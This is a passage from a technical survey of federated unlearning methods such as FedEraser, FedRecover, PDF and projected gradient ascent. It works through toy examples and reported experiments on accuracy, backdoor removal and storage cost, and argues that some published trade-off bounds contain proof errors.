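Papers that have measured such conflict in federations include *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation* (2026), which reports negative cosine similarity for the forget set, so the gradients it compares point more than 90 degrees apart. Gradients may conflict in only some of the directions in which the weights can move. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) splits a layer's update into separate directions and proves that, for small enough steps, improving one aim must worsen the other along any direction of strong conflict. Some later methods try to forget only along the remaining directions.

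Zhao and colleagues measure how far forgetting spills over into the retained clients' predictions. For linear regression, the objective with $\rho$ shifts the outputs on retained examples away from the retrained model's by exactly

$$\frac{\rho}{n}K_{rf}\left(I-\frac{\rho}{n}K_{ff}\right)^{-1}e_f$$

Here $e_f$ contains the retrained model's errors on the forgotten examples, and $K_{ff}$ measures how strongly changes aimed at those examples reinforce one another. The *retain cross-leverage*, $K_{rf}$, measures how strongly the same changes carry over to the retained examples. If the forgotten and retained examples depend on no weights in common, $K_{rf}$ is zero and the method can forget without reducing accuracy on the retained examples. In the one-weight example, both depend on the same weight, and the formula gives a shift of −2/3 for $\rho=1$, which is the move from 1 to 1/3.

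For neural networks, the formula is an approximation that holds near the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using models very close to the retrained one, and its predictions for retained examples had correlations of 0.72 to 0.97 with the actual changes. Starting from the original model instead could lead to a different solution, where the prediction failed. On a language model with about a billion parameters, scores computed before unlearning only roughly ranked which retained examples would change most, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.49.

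The damage also depends on the method, even when the models seem to have forgotten equally well. Zhao and colleagues used four iterative methods to make small networks forget one digit. With all four, accuracy on that digit fell to zero and the loss was nearly the same, at 4.37 to 4.40. But the typical change in outputs on retained images, relative to the retrained model, ranged from 0.009 to 0.440. The smallest change was largely due to that method's settings, which almost switched off its forgetting term once the loss was high.

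Huang and colleagues also tested their neuron-zeroing method on photographs of nine classes, with each client holding either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images. Removing the neurons for one class cut overall accuracy from 90.88% to 73.66%. For a client that had not asked for any forgetting, accuracy on a different class fell from 86.36% to 59.09%.

They then spared neurons that mattered to other clients and removed only those that mattered much more to the requesting client. The uninvolved client kept its 86.36% accuracy, and the requesting client's accuracy on the forgotten class still fell from 94.33% to 16.55%. But the uninvolved client's accuracy on that class also fell, from 100% to 27.78%. With 65 classes, the selective version left accuracy on the forgotten class unchanged for two of the three clients in the detailed results, perhaps because too few neurons served mainly the requesting client.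 These tests removed one class rather than a whole client, but they suggest that sparing shared neurons can leave the forgetting incomplete.

Wang and colleagues' ablation tests, which remove parts of their algorithm one at a time, support the same conclusion. Three of ten clients asked the federation to forget planted backdoors. The full algorithm reached 63.9% retained accuracy on CIFAR-10. A version that followed only the departing clients' gradients cut the backdoor success rate to 0.1%, but its retained accuracy was 33.5%. Removing just the step that keeps some updates at right angles to the retained clients' gradients resulted in 43.6% accuracy. The same clients left in each case, so missing data can't explain these differences.

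### When repair stops too early

Recovery training can undo some of the damage, so measured accuracy depends on how long it runs. Suppose a method that forgets too much has pushed the example's weight to 0, and each round of training on the retained clients halves the weight's distance to 1. The retained loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 after one round, then to 0.031 and 0.008 over the next two. Stopping after one round would therefore leave a loss that two more rounds would almost remove. The target loss also falls, from 4.5 towards 2. Some recovery of accuracy on the target client's data is therefore correct after over-forgetting. It becomes a problem only when that accuracy exceeds the retrained model's.

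Even without over-forgetting, repair can take a long time if the target client pulled the original model far from the retrained model. Bringing the weight from 1.4 to within 0.01 of the retrained model's weight takes six rounds at the same rate. If the target client's best weight were 101 instead of 3, the original model would start at 21 and need 11 rounds, while training from scratch, starting at 0, would need only seven. Allouah and colleagues prove more generally that when the forgotten data are very different from the rest, a standard unlearning procedure can take longer than retraining, even to forget a single example.

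If the loss is convex, repairing the model after unlearning will eventually work, but this isn't guaranteed for a deep network. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues constructed a small non-convex case in which unlearning leaves the model in a worse local minimum, and fine-tuning can't get it out.

A retrained model can also lose accuracy because it was trained for too few rounds, which distorts any comparison with it. In Wang and colleagues' tests with 20 clients on CIFAR-100, retraining lowered retained accuracy from 46.0% to 32.8% when one client left, and from 39.5% to 31.5% when five left. The loss was smaller when five clients left, although missing data alone should reduce accuracy more as more clients leave. The original models were trained for 2,000 rounds, while unlearning and recovery together took 200. If retraining also had only 200 rounds, too little training probably explains much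 of the loss. Their algorithm reached 47.5% after one client left, 14.7 points above the retrained model, but a fully retrained model might have scored much higher than 32.8%.

### Data differences, the target's weight and unique classes

In the one-weight example, let $p$ be the target client's share of the data and $d$ the distance between its best weight and the retained clients'. The original model then lies $pd$ away from the retrained one, and retraining raises the loss on everyone's data by

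$$\frac{(pd)^2}{2}$$

With $p=0.2$ and $d=2$, this is 0.08. Doubling either the target client's share or its distance from the others raises it to 0.32. The loss falls mainly on the target client, while the retained clients gain from the same move because this formula leaves out the value of extra data.

When the target client's data resemble everyone else's, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues can say how well the retrained model will do on them. Their bound is for a forget set $\mathcal{F}$ chosen at random from the training data. The probability that the retrained model's accuracy on $\mathcal{F}$ differs from its true test accuracy by at least $\epsilon$ is at most

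$$2\exp(-2|\mathcal{F}|\epsilon^2)$$

For 1,000 forgotten examples, a difference of five percentage points or more has a probability of at most about 1.3%. A method that forces accuracy on such a client's data well below test accuracy therefore almost certainly lowers it too far. Because the forgotten examples look like ordinary test examples, the method will also reduce the model's accuracy for everyone.

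When only the target client holds a class, by contrast, even perfect unlearning lowers accuracy on the original population. The retained clients may not notice, since none of them has examples of the class, but a badly chosen forgetting strength can still harm them. Zhao and colleagues found that the retrained model's total error on the forgotten digits was 4.6 times as large for a whole class as for a random set, partly because the class sets were about twice as big. The estimated cross-leverage was only 1.3 times as large. In their formula, larger errors make the same $\rho$ push the model farther past the retrained one.

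### Shao and colleagues' account of the trade-offs

The most explicit attempt to prove that federated unlearning involves trade-offs comes from Shao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning: a Perspective of Stability and Fairness*. They define three quantities, all better when lower. With $w^\star_{\text{ret}}$ as the best model for the retained clients and $w^\star$ as the best model for everyone, including the target client, these are

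$$V(w)=F_{\text{ret}}(w)-F_{\text{ret}}(w^\star_{\text{ret}})$$

$$S(w)=F(w)-F(w^\star)$$

$$Q(w)=\sum_{i\in\text{retained}}p_i'\,\big|\Delta f_i-\overline{\Delta f}\big|$$

$V$ is the excess loss on the retained clients, and $S$ is the excess loss on the original population. In $Q$, $\Delta f_i$ is the change in retained client $i$'s loss relative to $w^\star$, $\overline{\Delta f}$ is the average change, and $p_i'$ is client $i$'s share of the retained data. $Q$ is therefore zero if every retained client's loss changes by the same amount. When unlearning is random, Shao and colleagues use expected losses.

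They treat $V$ as the measure of successful forgetting, but it does not directly measure the target client's remaining influence. Suppose the target client's best weight is 1.05. The original model is then at 1.01, and its $V$ is only 0.00005 even though no unlearning has taken place. $V$ tests only the condition on retained loss, so the target loss needs a separate test.

In the main example,

$$V+S=\frac{(w-1)^2}{2}+\frac{(w-1.4)^2}{2}$$

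This has a minimum of 0.04 at $w=1.2$, so no model can make both quantities zero. That proves a trade-off between serving the old population and serving the new one, but not between forgetting and accuracy on the retained clients, because at $w=1$ the model matches the retrained one and the retained clients have their lowest possible loss.

### Testing the printed bounds

Shao and colleagues' Theorem 5.10 gives a general lower bound on this sum:

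$$V+S\ge\frac{P}{\sqrt{2}\,\mu}\,\big\|\nabla F_{\text{ret}}(w^o)-\nabla F_{\text{tar}}(w^o)\big\|^2+\delta+C_1$$

$P$ is the target client's share of the data, $w^o$ is the original model and $\mu$ is the curvature. The other terms account for imperfect original training ($\delta$) and for limits on how low $V$ can go ($C_1$). In the example, one full gradient step on the retained loss takes the weight from 1.4 to 1, where $V+S$ is 0.08. The gradients at 1.4 are 0.4 and −1.6, so their squared difference is 4. With $P=0.2$ and $\mu=1$, the first term on the right is about 0.57, and the other two are zero. As printed, the theorem therefore appears to require $V+S$ to be at least 0.57, although its true value here is 0.08.

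The proof in the appendix doesn't resolve this. Its expansion of $S$ for this step correctly gives 0.40 − 0.32 = 0.08. The next line replaces the subtracted part, made up of squared gradients, with a positive term. The justification is an upper limit on gradient size, but such a limit can't turn a negative term into a positive one.

According to Theorem 5.11, which concerns fairness, $2V+Q$ is at least the retained clients' lowest average loss with one shared model minus their average loss if each had its own best model. For example, two retained clients of equal size might have best weights of −1 and 1, and the target client a best weight of 0, all with the same quadratic loss as before. The best shared weight is 0 both before and after the target client leaves, so $V$ and $Q$ are both 0, and so is $2V+Q$. But the theorem's lower bound is 0.5, because each retained client has a loss of 0.5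 at the shared weight and 0 at its own best weight.

Here too the appendix has an uncorrected error. It replaces the clients' individual lowest losses with their lowest shared loss, which is higher, at a step where the inequality allows only a lower value. Its last line then has "at most" where the theorem has "at least". The numerical bounds are therefore unreliable, which leaves the qualitative lesson that when clients' data differ, a model can't suit the old and new populations equally well, and a departure can affect the retained clients unequally.

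### Shao and colleagues' experiments

Shao and colleagues ran experiments that don't depend on these proofs, and measured accuracy instead of loss. Ten clients each held four classes of CIFAR-10 images, and three of the clients then left. The unlearning method continued training on the other seven, with a penalty for raising the loss on the original population.

| Model | Accuracy on the original population | Accuracy on the retained population |
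|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.6% | not reported |
| Retrained model | 61.18% | 63.99% |
| Unlearned with penalty | 62.10% | 63.57% |

Retraining lowered accuracy on the original population by 2.42 points. The penalised method lowered it by 1.50 points (printed as 1.42 in the paper) and lowered accuracy on the retained population by 0.42 points. The differences are small, and Shao and colleagues don't report how much they vary across repeated runs.

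An unlearned model that beats a retrained one on the original population may still retain some of the target client's influence. In the one-weight example, minimising $V+S$ gives a weight of 1.2, where the target loss is 1.62 instead of the retrained model's 2, so some of that influence remains. A heavier penalty keeps the model even closer to the original. Shao and colleagues checked one class that only the departing clients held. Accuracy on it was 77.09% in the original model, 0% after retraining and 0.3% after penalised unlearning. The unlearned model had lost the ability to recognise that class, but this check can't show whether it had also forgotten the clients' examples of other classes.

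Another experiment varied how much the departing clients' data differed from the retained clients' data, with lower label-distribution settings meaning larger differences. The departing clients had 38% of the weight.

| Label-distribution setting | Points lost by retraining | Points lost with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.24 | 7.69 |
| 0.4 | 3.45 | 2.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The accuracy lost by retraining shrinks from 8.24 points to 0.26 as the two groups become more alike, which is consistent with the one-weight example. In a test set with ten equally common classes, losing one class that the model had recognised 77.09% of the time would lower accuracy by 7.7 points. Unique classes could therefore account for most of the 8.24-point loss at the lowest setting, where the penalty recovered only 0.55 points.

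Perfect unlearning can also be unfair to some retained clients. If the example's retained clients form two equal groups with best weights of 0 and 2, their joint optimum is still 1. But moving from 1.4 to 1 lowers the first group's loss from 0.98 to 0.5 and raises the second's from 0.18 to 0.5. The second group does worse because its data are more like the target client's. Shao and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 when clients 8 and 9 left and clients 1 and 3, which held similar data, lost considerable accuracy.

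Their fairness method gives more weight in training to retained clients whose loss has risen, and aims to keep every client's drop within 20 points. It reduced the unevenness $Q$ to 6.91, compared with 10.23 for retraining, and retained accuracy was 0.42 points below the retrained model's. Some of that evenness may come from staying closer to the original model, since leaving the model at $w^\star$, and so forgetting nothing, would give a $Q$ of zero.

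## Leaving the client out of the federated average

When a client leaves, the server can stop it from influencing the model any further by omitting it from the average in later rounds. The rounds it already took part in are harder to deal with. Some methods ignore them, some subtract the client's contributions, and others rerun a shortened version of the training without the client.

### Continued training

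The least demanding approach is to keep training with the retained clients and rely on later rounds to overwrite what the model learned from the target client. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Federated Unlearning* with five clients that had similar data. The target client had stamped a small square on 90% of its images and labelled them all as class 9. It left after 100 rounds on CIFAR-10 and after 50 rounds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

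| Backdoor success rate | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Before the client left | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| 10 rounds later (MNIST: 5) | 84.5% | 97.9% |
| 40 rounds later (MNIST: 20) | 48.8% | 95.7% |
| Retrained model | 10.1% | 10.1% |

The retrained model's 10.1% probably reflects the fact that about a tenth of the test images belong to class 9, rather than a trace of the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 76.5% to 80.0% over the same 40 rounds, slightly above the retrained model's 79.6%, so the backdoor could not be detected from this accuracy.

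The backdoor lasts because nothing in the retained clients' loss pushes against it. Suppose the one-weight model gets a second weight, $v$, that matters only for images with the trigger. The two losses are then

$$F_{\text{ret}}=\frac{(w-1)^2}{2},\qquad F_{\text{tar}}=\frac{(w-3)^2}{2}+\frac{(v-5)^2}{2}$$

Training with the target client moves $v$ from 0 to 5. After the client leaves, training moves $w$ back to 1, but the retained loss doesn't depend on $v$, so its gradient in that direction is zero and $v$ stays at 5 instead of the 0 it would have in a retrained model. Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay setting of 0.0005, halving $v$ would take about 139,000 steps. In a real network the trigger shares weights with other tasks, so ordinary training changes those weights too, which may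 be why the CIFAR-10 backdoor faded at all.

*Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning* (2023) gives a formula for how many rounds this "natural unlearning" needs. The number grows with the squared size of the leaving clients' gradients at the original model. In the example, the target client's gradient for $w$ is −1.6 there, which shows that the client was still pulling $w$ away from the value that suits the others. Its gradient for $v$ is zero because the model already fits the trigger perfectly. The formula measures how many rounds it takes to reach an optimum for the retained clients, and any value of $v$ is optimal for them, so it gives little information about whether a backdoor remains.

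For ordinary data, how much a departed client's influence fades depends on how much later training changes the relevant weights. Clients with very different data change the weights more from round to round, which may be why the influence faded faster on non-IID data in the test by Romandini and colleagues.

### Subtracting the stored updates

A server that has kept every client's updates can try to take the target client's out of the finished model:

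$$w_{\text{sub}}=w_T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_u\,U_u^{t}$$

Here $w_T$ is the original model after $T$ rounds, $U_u^t$ is the change that the target client made to the model in round $t$, and $p_u$ is its weight in the average. Leaving the client out in this way takes almost no time and needs no help from any client. However, it keeps the retained clients' later updates, which depended partly on the target client's.

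In the earlier example, three clients have best values of 2, 4 and 10, and the parameter is at 4.20 after they train together for ten rounds. Retraining without the third client for ten rounds would give 2.75, but subtracting that client's updates gives −2.44.

The error is this large because the clients' updates cancel out once training has settled. In each late round, the third client pulls the average up by 0.58 and the other two together pull it down by the same amount, so the parameter stays where it is. Subtraction removes the upward pull from every round and leaves the downward pull, so the error grows with each further round even though the model has stopped changing. If all three clients had the same best value, their updates would shrink to nothing as training settled, and the error would stop growing. Subtraction should therefore cause the largest errors when the target client's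 data are unlike the others'.

An experiment in Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), *Federated Unlearning*, also supports this. They started from the untrained model and added up the retained clients' stored updates, leaving out the target client's. This amounts to subtraction, except that it also rescales the remaining clients' weights to sum to 1. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, the result had a test accuracy of 40.8%, compared with about 56.7% for a retrained model. Storing only every second round could account for some of the loss, but it can't be the main reason, because another method that used the same stored rounds reached 56.2%.

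### Repair by distillation

Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022) subtract the target client's updates and then repair the model by knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. The original model acts as the teacher and the damaged model as the student. The server feeds unlabelled examples to both and adjusts the student to reduce the difference between their predictions:

$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{orig}}(x_j),\,p_w(x_j)\big)$$

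Here $p_{\text{orig}}(x_j)$ and $p_w(x_j)$ are the class probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to example $x_j$, and $m$ is the number of examples. The teacher's predictions replace labels, and no clients have to take part.

This can remove a backdoor because the server's examples don't contain the trigger. The teacher classifies them normally, so the student never sees how the teacher responds to images that contain it. Subtraction breaks the backdoor along with much of the model's other behaviour, and distillation then restores only the behaviour that the unlabelled examples elicit. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* describes a later version of the method specifically as a way to remove an attacker's contribution.

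The same repair is much less convincing for an ordinary client, because the teacher's predictions on ordinary images still reflect what it learned from that client. In the three-client example, the teacher's parameter is 4.20, so a student that matched it perfectly would also end at 4.20, far from the retrained model's 2.75, and the subtraction would have achieved nothing. A network with millions of weights can match its teacher on the server's examples without copying every weight, but Balordi and colleagues' warning that imitation can pass on membership signals applies here. A backdoor test can't detect this problem because it measures only the backdoor's influence, which the unlabelled examples leave out.

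The server also needs examples similar enough to the clients' data to restore the model's accuracy. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues doubt that strict privacy rules would always allow the server to hold such examples.

### FedEraser

Liu, Ma and colleagues used the uncalibrated sum of updates as a baseline for their method, FedEraser. Both methods restart from the untrained model and use the retained clients' stored updates, but FedEraser corrects each update with a little fresh training.

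1. During ordinary training, the server stores the clients' updates from one round in every $\Delta t$.
2. When a client asks to be forgotten, the server goes back to the initial model, which no client has trained. It applies the retained clients' first stored updates unchanged, because the target client had not yet influenced them.
3. For the next stored round, the server sends the rebuilt model to the retained clients. Each trains it briefly on its own data and returns a new update.
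4. The server gives the new update the length of the old one.
5. It averages these calibrated updates, adds the average to the rebuilt model and moves on to the next stored round.

For client $k$ and stored round $t$, the fourth step is

$$\widetilde{U}_k^{t}=\big\|U_k^{t}\big\|\,\frac{\widehat{U}_k^{t}}{\big\|\widehat{U}_k^{t}\big\|}$$

where $U_k^t$ is the stored update and $\widehat{U}_k^t$ is the new one. If the stored update was (3, 4), its length is 5. If brief training from the rebuilt model gives (0.6, 0), the calibrated update is (5, 0). The idea is that a short run of training is enough to find the right direction, and the old update supplies the distance that a full run would have covered. The paper's formula for the average also divides by the number of retained clients, although the weights already sum to 1. With 20 clients this would make every step 19 times too short. It is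 presumably a slip, since the text describes an ordinary weighted average.

Skipping rounds and shortening the training in the remaining rounds saves time. If the retained clients do a fraction $r$ of the original local training, the expected speed-up over retraining is $\Delta t/r$. With an interval of $\Delta t = 2$ and half the local training ($r = 0.5$), the expected speed-up is fourfold. The measured speed-ups on four datasets ranged from 3.4 to 4.8 times.

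| CIFAR-10 model | Test accuracy | Accuracy on target data | Loss on target data | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | not stated | not stated | 0.0119 | 3,380 |
| Retrained model | 56.7% | 57.7% | 0.0351 | 3,010 |
| Stored updates, uncalibrated | 40.8% | 33.9% | 0.1660 | 0.13 |
| FedEraser | 56.2% | 55.6% | 0.0203 | 751 |

Calibration recovers nearly all the accuracy that the uncalibrated version loses. Across the four datasets, FedEraser's test accuracy differed from the retrained model's by an average of 0.61 points. On CIFAR-10, a membership inference attack had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.951 against the original model and 0.629 against FedEraser's, which was slightly lower than its score against the retrained model.

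The losses on the target client's data are less reassuring. They are too small to be per-example averages at these accuracies, so they are useful only for comparing models. On CIFAR-10, FedEraser's loss moved only about 36% of the way from the original model's loss to the retrained model's. It stayed below the retrained model's loss, which may be a sign of incomplete forgetting, though Liu, Ma and colleagues seem to present it as an advantage. On MNIST and a dataset of shopping records, FedEraser's loss was higher than the retrained model's, so the error isn't always in the same direction.

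### Where FedEraser's errors come from

One source of error is the length of the stored updates, which the target client influenced as much as their direction. In the three-client example, an update's direction is just its sign. With updates stored in every round, FedEraser gets the signs right and reaches 1.92 after ten rounds. This is much closer to 2.75 than the −3.05 that the same updates give without calibration, but it is still some way off. The value is also still changing, since it was 2.57 one round earlier. At the end of the original training, the first client was still taking long steps to counteract the third. When FedEraser reuses those lengths, the first client overshoots its best value in one round and comes back in the next.

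More calibration training can't fix this. Liu, Ma and colleagues write that FedEraser becomes ordinary retraining when the retained clients do the full amount of local training. That contradicts their formula, which would still rescale each new update to the length of the old one. In the example, the result would be 1.92 however long the clients trained.

On the shopping records, lengthening the interval from 1 to 10 raised accuracy on the target client's data from 81.3% to 93.7%, even though skipping rounds should add further error. Liu, Ma and colleagues suggest that more of the client's influence remains when the interval is long. But test accuracy rose almost as much, from 80.1% to 92.1%, so the model seems to have improved in general. Replaying fewer updates could help if each one brings its own error, as in the three-client example.

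FedEraser's good results also depend on the setting. In the test with five similar clients by Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, it lowered backdoor success on CIFAR-10 to 5.9%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.5% to 40.1%. Recovery training raised accuracy to 60.5% after one round and 80.3% after 30, with backdoor success at about 10%, the same level as in the retrained model. When the client left after 20 rounds, FedEraser was only 1.1 times as fast as retraining, because there was little history to shorten. FedEraser does worse on non-IID data. *FedCARE* (2026) reports that it loses accuracy on both the target client's data and the retained data, and in the tests by Nguyen and Pham on very uneven CIFAR-10 data, its retained accuracy was 9.68%, no better than guessing.

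### The cost of keeping a history

FedEraser also needs a lot of storage. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11.2 million parameters, so one update is about 45 megabytes. If 16 clients take part in each of 150 rounds and the server stores every second round, it must keep 1,200 updates, or about 54 gigabytes. A longer interval reduces both the storage and the number of rounds to replay. *Federated Unlearning Over Wireless Networks* (2026) still uses this scheme for phones connected to a base station, and treats the number of stored rounds as the minimum number of unlearning rounds.

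The history is a privacy risk too, because updates can reveal information about the data behind them. Romandini and colleagues point out that the server must be able to link each stored update to a particular client. FedEraser never uses the target client's own updates, so the server can delete those immediately, but it has to keep the other clients' updates for as long as anyone might ask to be forgotten. FedEraser also needs the retained clients to come back and train. Huang and colleagues consider this unfair because one client's request creates work for all the others.

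*FedRecover* (2022), a method for repairing a model after an attack by malicious clients, avoids most of that work by estimating the new updates on the server. As Liu and colleagues explain in their survey, it adjusts each stored update for the difference between the old model and the rebuilt one:

$$\hat{g}_t^{\,i}=\bar{g}_t^{\,i}+H_t^i\,(\hat{w}_t-\bar{w}_t)$$

The stored update is $\bar{g}_t^{\,i}$, the stored and rebuilt models are $\bar{w}_t$ and $\hat{w}_t$, and $H_t^i$ describes how client $i$'s update changes as the model changes. In the three-client example, the first client's second update was −0.05, computed when the model was at 2.1. The rebuilt model is now at 1.375, and $H$ is −0.5 because each client moves half the remaining distance. The estimate is −0.05 + 0.3625 = 0.3125, exactly what the client would have returned. Unlike FedEraser, this estimate corrects the update's length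 as well as its direction.

The estimate is exact here only because the loss is quadratic. In a neural network, $H$ changes with the weights and the server can only approximate it, so errors build up over the rounds. In FedRecover, the retained clients therefore compute exact updates from time to time. The server also has to store the old global models, not just the clients' old updates. A later method, Crab, reduces the work by storing only selected updates and by starting from an old model on which the unwanted clients had little effect, instead of from the untrained one.

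### Retraining with selected clients

Nguyen and Pham developed a method called PDF, which uses records from the original training to choose some of the retained clients. Only these clients train the model during unlearning, and the method doesn't replay old updates. In their main tests, 25 of the 63 retained clients train for 20 rounds.

During the original training, the server tracks only the network's last layer, which uses the network's internal features to choose a class. For each client, it keeps an average direction of that layer's updates and an average of how closely they agreed with the update to the global model. Rounds in which the size of the clients' gradients jumps count 1.7 times as much as others in these averages. Nguyen and Pham call these rounds critical learning periods, on the theory that what a network learns then has a lasting effect.

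When a client asks to be forgotten, the server gives every retained client a score:

$$pd_i=\beta\,\bar{s}_i+(1-\beta)\,(1-c_i)$$

The first term rewards agreement with the global model, $\bar{s}_i$, and the second penalises similarity to the target client, $c_i$. Both quantities run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means the directions are unrelated. $\beta$ sets how much each term counts. Suppose one client has an agreement of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8, and another has 0.6 and 0.2. With $\beta=0.9$ the first client scores higher, at 0.83 to 0.62, but with $\beta=0.1$ the second scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.27.

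A high $\beta$ is supposed to favour retained accuracy and a low one to favour forgetting. The results below are for very uneven data (an alpha of 0.1).

| Dataset and model | Retained accuracy | Forgetting accuracy | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, $\beta=0.1$ | 82.60% | 0.00% | 50.01% |
| Fashion-MNIST, $\beta=0.5$ | 85.97% | 0.72% | 50.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, $\beta=0.9$ | 86.89% | 0.44% | 49.91% |
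| Fashion-MNIST, retrained | 88.20% | 0.44% | 50.32% |
| CIFAR-10, $\beta=0.1$ | 45.22% | 0.42% | 54.62% |
| CIFAR-10, $\beta=0.5$ | 54.48% | 0.00% | 54.76% |
| CIFAR-10, $\beta=0.9$ | 57.10% | 0.39% | 56.69% |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | 55.28% | 6.93% | 55.64% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9 improves retained accuracy by 4.29 points on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and by 11.88 points on CIFAR-10. Forgetting accuracy stays below 1% throughout and shows no consistent trend as $\beta$ rises; on CIFAR-10, it is slightly higher at 0.1 than at 0.9. The only hint of a trade-off is the membership AUC on CIFAR-10, which rises by about two points, from 1.02 below the retrained model's to 1.05 above it. Nguyen and Pham do not report how much results varied across repeated runs, so the rise could be due to chance.

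On this evidence, $\beta$ mainly controls how good a group of clients the server picks. A test with $\beta=1$, which would ignore the target client, would show whether the second term contributes anything, but the reported settings are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The choice of $\beta$ matters less as the group grows. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap in retained accuracy between the highest and lowest $\beta$ was 8.59 points with ten clients but only 1.58 with 35, and it would disappear with all 63.

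The test may be too easy to reveal a trade-off, because training by any clients the server picks counteracts the target client's false labels. For an ordinary client with correct labels, a low $\beta$ might measurably affect forgetting.

Nguyen and Pham also changed the selection rule while keeping $\beta$ at 0.5 and the number of clients at 25. The results are for CIFAR-10 with $\alpha$ at 0.1.

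| Clients selected | Retained accuracy | Forgetting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores (PDF) | 54.48% | 0.00% |
| Highest scores, all rounds counting equally | 49.60% | 0.19% |
| Lowest scores | 41.09% | 4.44% |
| Most similar to the target client | 37.65% | 7.65% |

The choice of clients matters for retained accuracy, which is 16.83 points lower with the clients most similar to the target. Forgetting accuracy rises to 7.65%, which is closer than PDF's 0% to the retrained model's 6.93%, although Nguyen and Pham take the rise as a sign of worse forgetting. A less accurate model makes more mistakes, and more of them will match the false labels by chance. With an alpha of 1, the same change of clients lowers retained accuracy by only 1.1 points. The ablation does not include a random choice of 25 clients, so it shows that some choices are bad but not how much better the score is than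 random selection.

How far PDF removes the target client's influence also depends on which weights the 20 rounds start from, and its equations don't specify this. If the rounds start from untrained weights, the target client's influence can remain only through the choice of clients. If they start from the original model, PDF continues training that model with a selected group of clients, and a backdoor could survive, as it did in the tests by Nguyen, Vu and colleagues.

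PDF needs far less storage than FedEraser. For 64 clients and ten classes, the last-layer records of a ResNet-18 take up about 1.3 megabytes. PDF is also reported to need 69% less communication than retraining. The figures match a retraining run that uses all 63 retained clients in each of 150 rounds, but the original training used only 16 clients per round. If retraining also used 16 per round, and the original training counted towards both totals, the reduction would be about 40%.

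The penalty on similarity could do harm when other clients hold data like the target client's. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) argues that unlearning should not remove information that the retained clients also provide. If a children's hospital leaves a federation, the clients most similar to it are the other children's hospitals. A low $\beta$ would tend to exclude them from the unlearning rounds, although a model retrained on all the remaining hospitals would still learn from their patients' data.

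## Gradient ascent on the client's data

Unlike continued training, replay and client selection, gradient ascent needs the target client's data. It uses them once more before the client leaves, to make the model worse at predicting them. It doesn't need a long history of updates, but the client has to cooperate and the ascent has to stop at the right moment.

### Training in reverse

Ascent reverses ordinary training by stepping along the gradient of the loss instead of against it, with a step size of $\eta$:

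$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,\nabla F_{\text{tar}}(w)$$

In the one-weight example, the target client's gradient is $w-3$ and the original model is at 1.4. With $\eta=0.25$, one step takes the weight to 1, which is the retrained model's weight. The next two steps take it to 0.5 and −0.125, and the retained loss rises from 0 to 0.63. Each step is longer than the last because the gradient grows as the weight moves away from 3, and the formula gives no way to tell that the updates should stop at 1.

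Classifiers have the same problem because their usual loss, cross-entropy, has no upper limit. For one example it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 50%, 4.6 at 1% and 9.2 at 0.01%. A model that assigns the correct class 1% already gets the example wrong, but ascent can keep raising the loss indefinitely.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation*, note that the slope of this loss with respect to $p$ is also unlimited, so gradients can explode as $p$ nears zero. But the slope with respect to the network's raw score for the correct class is $p-1$, which never exceeds 1 in size. It is −0.01 when $p$ is 99% and −0.99 when $p$ is 1%. Ascent therefore starts slowly on a well-trained model, speeds up, and stays near its full strength long after the model's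 answer is wrong. The gradients for the weights can still explode, because they also depend on the other layers' weights, which ascent may enlarge.

Earlier work had used ascent to remove a handful of examples. Halimi and colleagues warn that several steps of ascent on a whole client's data are likely to produce a nearly random model. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) say in *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning* that the result can even be worse than random guessing, because ascent trains the model to avoid correct answers. When Pan and colleagues replaced the bounded loss in their own method with ordinary ascent, retained accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 1.4%, from 39.9% with the full method.

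### Projected gradient ascent

Halimi and colleagues' method, projected gradient ascent, limits how far the model can move.

1. The target client calculates a *reference model*, which is the average of the other clients' latest models.
2. Starting from the reference model, it takes ascent steps on batches of its own data.
3. If a step takes the model further than a distance $\delta$ from the reference model, the client moves it back to the nearest point within that distance.
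4. The client stops early if the model crosses a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise after five passes over its data.
5. It sends the result to the server, and the retained clients carry out a few rounds of recovery training.

The client can calculate the reference model without seeing anyone else's. If $N$ clients of equal size took part in the last round, $w_T$ is the resulting global model and $w_u$ is the target client's own contribution to it, then

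$$w_{\text{ref}}=\frac{N w_T-w_u}{N-1}$$

For example, if five clients' values average 2 and the target client returned 4, the other four must average (10 − 4)/4 = 1.5. This calculation works only if every client took part in that round and the target client kept its last model. Mora, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Unlearning Made Practical*, consider both requirements unrealistic for many federations.

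The models within $\delta$ of the reference model form a ball. For a model outside it, the third step is

$$\mathcal{P}(w)=w_{\text{ref}}+\delta\,\frac{w-w_{\text{ref}}}{\|w-w_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

With the reference model at (0, 0) and $\delta=5$, a step to (6, 8) puts the model at a distance of 10 from the reference, and the projection moves it back to (3, 4).

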